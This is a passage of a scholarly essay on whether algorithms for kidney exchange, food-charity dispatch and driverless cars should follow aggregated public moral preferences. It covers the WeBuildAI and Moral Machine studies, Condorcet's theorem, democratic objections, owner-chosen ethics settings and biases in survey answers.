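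Nearly all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. A patient with type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. For pairs with such a patient or donor, a high score greatly improved the chance of a transplant and a low score greatly reduced it. Other pairs had about the same chance under both programs. So the public's disapproval of a 70-year-old heavy drinker could greatly reduce that patient's chance of a transplant if the patient had type O blood, but it had little effect if the patient's blood type was easy to match.

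The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom. In principle, this can change a decision. Suppose the program must choose between saving one patient from the top profile and one from the bottom, or saving two from the second profile. The original scores favour the first option (1.003 against 0.473), while the evenly spaced ones favour the second (1.998 against 1.993). But the change made very little difference in the simulations, which is reassuring because the survey is much better evidence for the order of the profiles than for the distances between them.

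Freedman and colleagues say a real exchange would need more than two values for each attribute. The people judging would also need expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say. They take no position on whether giving some patients priority in this way would be good.

### When people rank patients differently

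Because the adapted program uses a single set of scores, it always breaks a tie between two healthy 30-year-olds in favour of the one who rarely drinks, even though some participants preferred the one who drank heavily. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, replaced the scores with a distribution of weights for youth, light drinking and good health, fitted to the same survey answers. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor.

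In 50 simulated runs of each program, the new version again matched about 62% of patients. It gave kidneys to the favoured profiles more often than the ordinary program, but less often than the version with fixed scores. Freedman recorded where each recipient's profile stood in the ranking drawn for that donor, from 1 for the favourite to 8 for the least favoured. In the median run, the average rank was 3.24 for the new version, which uses random weights, 3.66 for the version with fixed scores, and 4.06 for the ordinary program, which has no priorities.

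The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the new program chose recipients using the same rankings that were then used to grade it. Programs that never saw those rankings were unlikely to do better. The experiment does show that an exchange can give minority views some influence without reducing the number of transplants. But as with random dictatorship, whether a heavy drinker gets a kidney may depend on whose views the program happens to draw.

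### Twenty-three voters at a food charity

412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors in Pittsburgh, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose the recipient, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. Under pressure, they tended to choose convenient recipients, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to distribute food more fairly, but sending it to needier areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

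Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an algorithm with 23 participants: three staff members, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six representatives of donors (one couple took part together and counted as one volunteer). The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and earlier interviews suggested that they generally did not know how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

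Each participant began with 40 to 50 comparisons between two recipients of a donation. The descriptions gave travel time, the number of clients, poverty, income and access to fresh food in the area, how recently and how often the organisation had received donations, and the type of food on offer. The researchers left out the kind of organisation because it might suggest clients' race, sex or age and lead to prejudice. They fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the same type of weighted sum that Noothigattu and colleagues used for cars, to each person's answers.

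Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each attribute. Many then answered further comparisons to update the fitted model. Finally, the researchers showed them both models without saying which was which, went through the cases where the two gave different results, and asked which better represented their beliefs. Of the 15 who reached this stage, 10 chose the fitted model and 5 chose their own rules.

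Writing rules gave people a chance to catch their own inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rules that size should not matter. But people's priorities also changed with the format. A staff member who stressed poverty and income when writing rules gave more importance to travel time when comparing particular organisations. She found the model based on her rules appealing as an ideal, but chose the one based on her comparisons as the better guide in practice. Neither model obviously captures her real moral preference, and a project that used only one format would have missed the difference.

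### How accurate the models were

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) put the accuracy of the food models at about 90%. *WeBuildAI* reports lower accuracy. The fitted models of 14 participants predicted an average of 83% of their answers on 50 new comparisons per person, with a range of 56% to 94%. The rules that people wrote themselves predicted 78% on average. One participant chose his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over the fitted model, which predicted 90%, because he trusted his principles more than his case-by-case choices.

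The algorithm keeps all 23 models and combines their rankings for every donation using the Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. There is time to do this because choosing where to send a donation is not a split-second decision. But keeping all the models also means that the choice of voting rule matters, unlike in the system for cars, where one summary model had replaced the voters.

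Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is robust to prediction errors. They assume that each voter's model produces a noisy version of that voter's true ranking, in which small errors are more likely than large ones. If one organisation's true Borda score is well ahead of another's, the chance that errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. An organisation that one model ranks too high and another ranks too low ends up with roughly the right total. Rules that depend on head-to-head majorities, such as Copeland's, lack this protection because a few errors can reverse a close majority.

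The proof requires the errors to be independent, and some probably were not. Several participants thought medium-sized organisations deserved more than either small or large ones. A weighted sum cannot represent that preference, so its errors about size will be similar for all of these participants, and adding up their votes will not cancel these errors. The researchers tried a formula that allowed for such preferences, but with so few answers per person, its predictions were slightly worse overall.

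Participants decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff members, so each had about five times as much influence as a recipient organisation and eight times as much as a donor. Participants justified this by saying that the staff knew the whole operation. That may well be sensible, but it leaves nearly half the vote with the staff, whose power the system was meant to share out.

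### What happened to the food

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated over five months in 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is all to one) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
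| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor areas and still shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured the poor.

These results come from a simulation on past records, in which no food was actually delivered. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not handle that type of donation, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone and agrees to take it. The comparison also cannot establish that voting caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution partly to dispatchers remembering the organisations they had used recently, and any formula that counted distance, need and the time since the last donation might have corrected that. A fair test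 of the voting would compare the algorithm with a simple formula written by the charity's managers.

Participants said that having a say made the algorithm fairer, and eight of them came to view the charity more favourably. Staff learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. She still trusted the algorithm, but was glad that a person would make the final decision.

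### What became of the algorithm

The version the researchers built showed dispatchers the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with their scores and how each group of participants had ranked them, and left the choice to the dispatcher. In 2019 Lee and colleagues said their next step was to put it into use. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Technology to Help People Facing Food Insecurity*, written around 2020, still describes gathering data so that the charity could eventually use AI.

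The charity now uses a descendant of it. In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that makes software for food charities, introduced a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the feature to a partnership with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. The software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food and ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or have not received a donation for a while, but the dispatcher still decides. 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatch coordinator says the tool has helped staff spread donations to newer and underserved organisations.

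As described, this tool ranks organisations without individual models or a vote. It also omits local data on food insecurity, because the available figures do not cover every area the software serves. The tool therefore seems to reflect the project's main priorities but not to use its voting method. Procaccia (2026), in the university lecture *Social Choice and AI*, still presented the case using the results from the 2018 records.

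Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the feature began. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the software's makers and has no comparison group. Deliveries to sites chosen for their unusually low counts would tend to rise somewhat anyway, and deliveries to all sites would tend to rise if donations were growing.

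### Asking the public or the people affected

The people surveyed about kidneys had no apparent stake in the answer, while participants in the food project had an obvious one. Having no stake makes it easier to be impartial. A 70-year-old waiting for a kidney, for example, has a strong reason to say that age should not count.

The food participants showed more restraint than this might suggest. Nearly all of them, including the donors, gave donors the lowest or joint-lowest share of voting power. Lee and colleagues add that nobody could easily gain from dishonest answers, because each model votes on many donations that its owner cannot foresee. This is persuasive for factors that change from one donation to the next, such as distance, but less so for lasting ones such as size, because a small pantry that awarded points for small size would benefit every time. Missing out on a carload of food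 also matters much less than missing out on a kidney, so restraint at a food charity is weak evidence of how patients would vote.

The people affected usually know more, and the food participants also had up to five sessions to think, while the kidney survey took only a few minutes. But not every question calls for expertise. A surgeon can explain what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, yet Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. It seems reasonable to let the public help decide such questions of value and to have experts supply the facts. Freedman also suggests that experts might correct the results. Without limits, such corrections would return control to the committee whose judgement the survey was meant to replace.

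Neither project reached the people with the most to lose. The online survey did not seek out kidney patients, and the food project heard from its hungriest beneficiaries only through others. All but one of the volunteers recruited by email were white. A group of stakeholders is not necessarily representative, and a small one can leave out whole categories of affected people.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US policy for organs from deceased donors, has tried to combine the two sources. It planned to replace rigid patient categories with a single score built from many attributes (OPTN, 2022). In January 2022, it opened online exercises in which people could say how much each attribute should count, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022). Its Patient Affairs Committee then discussed the results, and OPTN's *Patient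 Affairs Committee Meeting Summary* (2022) describes the aim as adding a patient's perspective.

The network's committee members could also see what a set of weights would do. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 kidney policies and built a website where committee members could compare the outcomes. Comparing outcomes requires a different kind of judgement from choosing between two imaginary patients. The 289 people in the kidney survey were never asked whether they would accept a rule whose burden fell almost entirely on patients with hard-to-match blood types.

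## Whether a machine ought to do what most people would choose

Suppose researchers fixed every fault in the kidney survey by recruiting a representative sample, repeating the questions until the answers stopped changing, and explaining how the rule would affect patients with hard-to-match blood types. They would then know quite accurately what people prefer, but they would still need a reason for a kidney exchange to act on those preferences.

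Some critics think that the Moral Machine's admirers skipped this step. Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warns against using the experiment to settle what ought to happen. The experiment began as a description of what people believe, and then became the basis for a voting system for cars. According to Rigley's (2022) summary of the article, which has the same title, Etienne objects that the respondents gave first reactions instead of reasoning, and that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce knowledge.

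The philosopher John Harris is angrier, and Savulescu and colleagues quote him as calling it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preference might decide who lives and who dies. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply to Harris point by point in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024). They quote a comparison with trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

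The comparison is slightly unfair, because Moral Machine users judged what the car should do, not what they would like to be true. A closer parallel would be asking people what shape they think the world is. A survey would be an odd way to settle that question, but most people would answer correctly. Still, Harris and Etienne are correct that defenders of the matching aim have to bridge the is-ought gap. Four arguments are meant to do so.

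### Ethicists do not agree

A driverless car needs some rule for emergencies, since even "always brake and never swerve" is a rule. People don't agree on a moral theory that could supply the rule, and nobody is entitled to pick one for everyone else, so the car should follow society's own view, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed.

Moral theories disagree even when they share a starting point. Savulescu and colleagues note that many of them accept that all persons have equal standing. Utilitarians take this to mean counting everyone's happiness and pain equally, Kantians take it to mean respecting a dignity that everyone has, and some egalitarians take it to mean exposing everyone to equal risk.

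Expert committees also differ on practical details. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, compare the priority points that two American kidney exchange programs used before 2016. One program gave a patient 3 points for being at the same transplant centre as the donor and 2 for being 17 years old, while the other gave 25 and 100.

Disagreement among experts does not make the public an authority. Physicists disagree about dark matter, but nobody proposes settling the question by public vote. The public also disagrees, so a designer who follows the strongest preferences still has to decide whose to use. Awad and colleagues suggested three preferences as building blocks for a universal machine ethics: sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young. But Savulescu and colleagues point out that in the Eastern cluster the preference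 for the young was weaker than the preference for people who obey the law, and that in the Southern cluster high status counted nearly as much as youth.

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from moral aggregation, which combines different values within a machine's moral reasoning. In principle, a designer without an agreed theory could use moral aggregation instead of polling the public.

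A defender can reply that the argument depends only on nobody else having a better claim to decide, not on the public being experts. Without a vote, officials may appeal to whichever theory or ethicist supports what they already think. That is a fair objection to letting officials decide, but it changes the question from who is likely to judge correctly to who is entitled to choose.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

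A more ambitious argument is that the public is likely to be right collectively. It relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group of judges must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each judge is more likely than not to choose correctly, and their errors are independent, then a majority of the judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

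The effect is surprisingly large. It also works in reverse when each judge is more likely to be wrong:

| Number of judges | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 51% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 74% | under 0.01% |
| 10,001 | over 99.99% | 98% | under 0.01% |

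If a million people vote, the majority will probably be right even if each person is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This mathematics underlies Conitzer and colleagues' hope that a system combining many people's moral judgements might do better than any one of them.

Condorcet's theorem applies only if moral questions have correct answers for the judges to find. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs and traditions of a person or group, so no single answer is correct for everyone. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this view fits more easily with giving weight to public preferences. That may be so, but the majority would then be helping to create the right answer instead of detecting it, and the theorem would give no reason to follow the majority.

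If moral questions have correct answers, how close a survey's average comes to them depends on what sort of mistakes people make. Suppose respondents rate how much a person's social status should count, on a scale where the correct answer is 0. Each answer includes random noise, typically 20 points in either direction, and a bias of 5 points in favour of high status that everybody shares. The noise typically moves the average of 100 answers by 2 points, the average of 10,000 by 0.2, and the average of a million by 0.02. The bias moves all three averages by 5 points, so as the survey grows, its average settles near 5 instead of 0.

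A shared bias can also make the majority wrong, even when each judge is usually right. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60% of the time overall. On three quarters of the questions, each is right 70% of the time. On the remaining quarter, a common prejudice lowers that to 30%. The majority will almost always be right when the prejudice is absent and almost always wrong when it is present, so it will be right about 75% of the time, not 98%. Adding a million judges with the same prejudice will not improve that.

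Something like this seems to have happened with the Moral Machine's data. The voting system for cars would kill a homeless person rather than someone who was not homeless, as The Outline learned when it asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers behind the system. The system had removed a lot of noise but kept a preference that many of the voters rejected, judging by the website's sliders.

Some of the error may come from the questions. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that a forced choice between barely described people makes users rely on whatever labels they see. These labels reveal very little about anyone's worth, since some homeless people are combat veterans, some doctors have abused their patients, and "criminal" covers both a marijuana user and a mass murderer. If Jaques is right, a badly framed question can bias millions of people in the same direction,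 and averaging will not remove that bias. Jaques also notes, following the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, that people's preferences depend on other people's preferences, which is another reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

History makes it hard to assume that people are at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people once believed, in some cases almost universally, that women should be subordinate, that white people were superior and that heretics deserved persecution. An enormous poll at the time would have favoured these views with great statistical confidence. They add that future generations may see our preference for humans over animals, the strongest preference in the Moral Machine experiment, as a similar prejudice.

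Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities are sometimes wrong, but reply that this does not show they are usually wrong. Savulescu and colleagues go a little further and give extra weight to an intuition that many cultures share, unless somebody has traced it to prejudice or bias. Both points seem correct, but neither restores the near certainty that would follow from the theorem. A poll can show a 90% majority whether people are right or share the same mistake, so evidence that they are reliable on a particular question has to come from outside the poll.

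### What democracy requires

The case for following the public might hold even if the public is wrong. Rules for driverless cars impose risks on everyone who uses a road, including people who object to the rules. In a democracy, people should have a part in making such rules. Surveys let large numbers of people take part, so on this argument the cars should do what the surveys favour.

The last step goes too far, because helping to make a rule is different from getting the rule that most people prefer. Savulescu and colleagues accept that an unpopular law can be legitimate if elected representatives pass it. Elected representatives also work within a constitution, and courts can overrule them, but a survey has none of these safeguards. Etienne, in the abstract of a talk, even calls theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

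One danger is what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority. Mill worried about more than oppressive laws. He thought that people also needed protection against prevailing opinion, because a society can impose its ideas on dissenters without legal penalties. An algorithm that applies the majority's moral view in every car would be an unusually efficient way of doing so. (Averaging people's weights can make this worse, because, as Feffer and colleagues showed, a minority may win less than its proportional share of disputes.)

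Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should save the elderly or the young. They would give the majority a decisive role in working out public morality, except where the majority turns against an identifiable minority. This exception seems sensible, but it is large, since it would exclude preferences about fitness and social status, and probably age, while leaving the preference for saving more lives.

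Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, adds that the law has already dealt with killing some people to save others, and much more carefully than a website could. His main examples are two English cases. In 1884, a court rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. In 2000, judges allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after a long legal process. Harris thinks it absurdly naive to settle comparable questions in advance by collecting people's preferences.

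In their reply, Paulo and colleagues point out that legislatures can change the law, so a preference isn't immoral just because the law now forbids acting on it. They also distinguish the sailors' emergency from the regulation of cars, where officials can think in advance about accidents that are very likely to happen. These points answer the claim that the law has settled the question, but they don't answer Harris's point about procedure, since a legislature must change the law openly and within constitutional limits.

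Liberal democracies try not to impose one set of fundamental values on everybody. They often manage this because people with different values can support the same policy for different reasons. In *The compromise of the machines*, Harry Farmer argues that this can't work for machine ethics, because choosing a car's principles means deciding which principles are best. This is probably too pessimistic, since a utilitarian and someone who wants the best chance of surviving an accident can both favour saving the larger group.

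Farmer's remedy is a citizens' assembly, whose members get information and time and must discuss the question with people who disagree. Farmer expects the discussion to bring people closer together, and expects the losers to accept the result more readily than they would after a secret ballot. An assembly would address much of Etienne's complaint about unreasoned answers. But it would hear from far fewer people, and its conclusions might differ from what most people would choose on their own.

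What remains of the democratic argument is the modest premise that public support counts in a policy's favour. Other considerations can outweigh it.

### When people refuse the machine

The most practical argument for doing what most people would choose is that even a morally perfect program would achieve nothing if its ethics offended people so much that they refused to use it or to let others use it. Bonnefon and colleagues call such refusal the "Ethical Opt-Out". For example, people can decline to buy a driverless car or to register as organ donors, and Americans in some states can elect judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

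As an argument for matching people's preferences, this would also count in favour of racist cars if enough customers refused to buy cars that treated all races alike. It also gives buyers more influence than pedestrians, who cannot avoid the cars other people buy.

The argument from sales could even lead to cars that satisfy people's preferences as customers but ignore their moral preferences. A manufacturer worried about sales would pay attention to what people say they would buy, which in the 2015 surveys was a car that protects its passengers.

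Bonnefon and colleagues are neutral on whether to accommodate the public's views or try to change them. They say that policymakers need to understand those views in either case. They are right, and this is a good reason to do surveys, but it doesn't show that machines should follow the results.

Savulescu and colleagues would let governments offer people incentives to buy the more ethical car, or even compel them to. There is also a case for compromise. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a government might accept a somewhat worse rule for rare emergencies to get the cars onto the road sooner and save more lives overall. It could withdraw this concession to buyers once people trusted the cars.

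### One accident or a million

Jaques thinks all of this starts from the wrong question. A person who swerves makes one choice, but an algorithm makes the same choice wherever the same conditions arise, so it is a policy. An answer that seems acceptable for a single accident may be terrible as a general rule.

Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where cars act on the preference for sparing the young, so every car veers away from children and towards the elderly. Children could run about safely, but old people would risk their lives by going shopping. If cars always avoided pedestrians in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement, sensible people would walk in the road. A rule that spares only pedestrians who cross legally amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, although it looks more promising.

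The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there move slowly and can usually stop, so a rule for unavoidable crashes would seldom apply. But the worry behind it is realistic. In the kidney simulation, even using preferences only to break ties greatly reduced some patients' chances of a transplant.

Looking at the whole pattern also reveals other solutions. A town can build guardrails, add crossings and make them easier for drivers to see, so that fewer cars meet a pedestrian they cannot avoid. For the remaining cases, Jaques suggests that the fairest rule might involve chance.

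The public can still contribute something useful, but researchers should ask about rules and their effects. For example, Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether regulators should step in if one model of car kills two pedestrians for every passenger who dies in it and another kills seven. Regulators have stepped in before, when many banned the rigid metal bars that some drivers fitted to the front of their cars, because the bars caused disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Jaques would like to build a game about such questions that is as much fun as the Moral Machine.

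### Advice and instructions

The Moral Machine's creators claim less for its results than their critics often suppose. Their Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, says that nobody should turn the results directly into policy or give them to engineers to code into cars. The results should inform experts, who remain free to reject them. Experts who do so should expect a public reaction and think carefully about how to explain their decision.

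They also suggest using public preferences to break ties between experts. Their example is the German ethics commission, which recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. They see this as an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions. A programmer deciding whether a car should hit one person or three would not know which recommendation to follow, and could learn something from the public's strong preference for saving more people.

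Even the figures for this preference are disputed. Paulo and colleagues report that, in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of participants still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, and 17.9% chose equality. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) suspects that the two figures are swapped. That seems unlikely. In the first study, 39.7% chose equality on this question. The second study described equality less attractively, and support for it on the question about age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% fits that pattern far better than a rise to 81.6%.

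Several criticisms can be answered if surveys are treated as advice and people make the decision. Harris accuses the researchers of presuming that public agreement makes it morally permissible to kill people outside a car to protect the people inside it. Using surveys as advice does not require that presumption, and Moral Machine users slightly preferred to spare pedestrians. Etienne's objection to moving from "people prefer this" to "this is right" is also much weaker, because somebody has to give moral reasons before the preference has any effect. This defence applies to the food charity's algorithm, which gave a dispatcher a list, but not to the system that Noothigattu and colleagues designed, which would choose the outcome itself.

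Jaques's objection applies to advice as much as to instructions, because a misleading question is as unhelpful to a policymaker as to a programmer. Public preferences used as a tie-breaker are also not really advice, because they decide the outcome when experts are evenly split, and any bias that most people share carries over into the decision.

The opposite danger is that officials who may ignore a survey whenever they like might cite it only when it agrees with them. They could guard against this by saying beforehand what would justify overriding the public, and by publishing their reasons each time they do.

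### Leaving the public out

Harris regards the Moral Machine's results as useless. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has a more general reason for ignoring them. He suspects that our intuitions about particular cases come from discarded religions, distorted views of sex and the body, and customs that helped groups survive in the distant past. On this view, it would be best to forget these intuitions and rely on moral theory.

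But somebody has to choose the theory, and a theory cannot justify its own selection. Savulescu and colleagues argue that many ethical theories, and perhaps all of them, rest partly on intuitions, including some about particular cases. These intuitions come from a small number of philosophers, whose backgrounds and experiences may be quite unusual. A theory chosen without the public would therefore still depend partly on intuition, and excluding the public might replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

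Philosophers' intuitions would deserve special authority if training made them more reliable, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Paulo and colleagues quote a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of the order or wording of dilemmas on people's moral judgements.

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that ethicists' first reactions may be no better than other people's, but think that their training helps them examine a question more deeply and justify their conclusions. This is a good reason to ask ethicists for arguments, which other people can check, but not to prefer their unexplained verdicts on trolley problems.

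### Letting each owner decide

If neither the majority nor the experts should make the final decision, each owner could choose the car's ethics. A buyer might select a moral framework when ordering the car, or a passenger might set one before a taxi ride. Nyholm (2018) opens an overview of the subject by asking whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". Different settings seem to suit a society where people disagree about morality, since nobody would have to ride in a car that followed someone else's principles.

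The main objection is that a car's settings affect people who did not choose them. Savulescu and colleagues expect owners to favour people like themselves, or more probably their own families, which would leave almost everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone owns a car, and that each car either minimises deaths or protects its owner. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of death per million:

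| This owner's car | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their owners |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 7 | 12 |
| Protects its owner | 5 | 10 |

Whatever the others do, this owner is safer with a protective car. The same is true of everyone else, so they all choose one, and each faces a risk of 10 instead of the 7 they would face if every car minimised deaths. No owner can fix this alone, because switching to a car that minimises deaths would raise their own risk to 12. A law requiring every car to minimise deaths would make all of them safer. Pedestrians without cars would need such a law even more, because they would have no setting to choose.

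Real owners may be less selfish than this. Krügel and Uhl's participants moved their car away from vehicles carrying more people even when this slightly increased their own risk. But if a few owners choose selfish settings, this can put pressure on everyone else to do the same, much as one heavy car gives other drivers a reason to buy one too.

Farmer raises a problem that would remain even if every owner were generous. People's intuitions do not neatly match general principles. Someone may happily choose "save the greatest number" and then be appalled by what the car does in a case they had not considered. Farmer thinks it unfair to hold individuals responsible for outcomes they can neither predict nor judge in advance, and would rather have society take that responsibility together. A legislature would find the outcomes just as hard to predict, but it could study accident records and change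 the rule for everyone.

Owners might still have some say, within limits, in how their cars handle risk. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, propose dividing ethical decisions between national regulations, manufacturers' policies and buyers' own moral attitudes. One way to do this would be to let owners accept more risk than the law requires but never shift extra risk onto others. An owner could then choose a car that gives cyclists more room at some risk to the owner. Even that choice would not be purely personal if the owner's children were in the car, because they would share the risk.

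## How biases in people's answers can be identified and corrected

Participants in the kidney survey tended to choose the lighter drinker, but their choices alone cannot show why. Some may have thought that people who damage their own health should wait longer. Some may have expected a heavy drinker to get fewer good years from the transplant. Others may just have looked down on drinkers. All of them would have chosen the same patient, and a preference model would have given drinking the same weight for each of them. Most people would call contempt for drinkers a bias, but concern for responsibility or medical benefit may be a value.

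Interviews reveal more about people's reasons. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients treated drinking and smoking as evidence of how well a patient would do after the transplant. Others held patients accountable for their past drinking and smoking, especially if they had known the danger. A few thought that past habits should not count, or first wanted to know whether the patient had been treated for addiction. But hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that they despise alcoholics, so interviews are poor at detecting stigma.

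An experiment could separate the reasons by telling respondents more about the drinker. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose this for age, which may matter to people only as a sign of life expectancy. Researchers would vary life expectancy independently of age and see which of the two drives the choices. For drinking, the three reasons predict different results:

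| What respondents learn about the heavy drinker | If they care about responsibility | If they care about medical benefit | If they look down on drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking did not cause the kidney disease | Preference for the lighter drinker weakens | No change | No change |
| The transplant would help both patients equally | No change | Preference disappears | No change |
| Both facts | Preference weakens | Preference disappears | No change |

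If respondents still put the drinker last after learning both facts, stigma becomes a more likely explanation. But it is not certain, because respondents may not believe the researchers, or may blame the drinker for being reckless in general.

Finding the reason for people's answers also does not settle whether that reason is a good one. Savulescu and colleagues point out that utilitarians care about responsibility only because of the consequences of rewarding or penalising it, whereas contractualists, who ask what rules people could agree to under fair conditions, can appeal directly to what patients deserve.

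### Influences that few people would defend

Biases are easier to recognise when the influence has nothing to do with the people in the dilemma. Savulescu and colleagues cite experiments in which the wording of a trolley problem, or the respondent's mood, affected the answers. Flattery or suggestion can also affect answers. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions and then gave them an assessment of their morality, supposedly from an AI but really chosen at random. Participants who were told that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured kidney patients with longer to live.

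Respondents' answers also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies in the United States and Denmark with pictures like those on the Moral Machine website. In the last one, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 choices between killing a driverless car's passengers and killing pedestrians. Everyone answered first as an observer, then as a passenger and as a pedestrian in random order. Half of the design allowed five seconds for each choice and the other half allowed a minute. The table gives the share of choices that sacrificed the pedestrians:

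| Imagined viewpoint | Five seconds | One minute |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

The same people's answers shifted by 15 to 23 percentage points when they switched viewpoints. Some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly. But viewpoint also mattered in the online studies, where each participant took only one. In the first of these, 32% of people imagining themselves as the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those imagining themselves as the pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes that self-interest had limits, since most of the imaginary passengers still chose to die.

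Asking people to answer as observers does not reliably make them neutral. Across the six online studies, the observers' answers differed significantly from the pedestrians' but not from the passengers'. Frank and colleagues suspect this is because most participants often travelled by car. If so, even a representative survey of Americans would give too much weight to the passenger's point of view.

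Where the passenger of a driverless car sits also affects people's answers, even though the passenger can't control the car from any seat. In a study of 302 people, the odds that respondents would sacrifice the pedestrian were 2.2 times as high with the passenger in the back seat as with the passenger in the driver's seat. Frank and colleagues think people still hold whoever sits in front partly responsible for the car.

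Haste is less clearly a source of bias. People with more time sacrificed the pedestrian more often, and Frank and colleagues consider this a distortion that researchers should worry about. But someone who thinks a car must never endanger bystanders to save its passengers will say the hurried answers were right. The online studies probably also exaggerate the effect. They dropped participants who answered too slowly for the hurried group or too quickly for the unhurried one (about a quarter of the sample in the first study), so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the time they had. In the laboratory, where the computer enforced the time limit, the gap was 3 to 11 points.

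Researchers can introduce bias with a badly drawn picture. In one of the online studies, respondents were more protective of a pedestrian crossing on a red light than of one crossing normally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers then noticed that people might have taken the red light to be the car's. More answers to the same picture would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. When the researchers redrew the picture for the laboratory study, crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6.

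### Leaving attributes out

The simplest correction is to leave attributes that should not count out of both the questions and the program, so that the preference model cannot use them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take their list of these attributes from the public. In their team's preliminary surveys, nearly all participants wanted decisions about kidney transplants to ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth and dependence on government support. Participants disagreed about whether mental health, criminal records and dependents should count. Most thought alcohol abuse should count, whether it came before or after the diagnosis.

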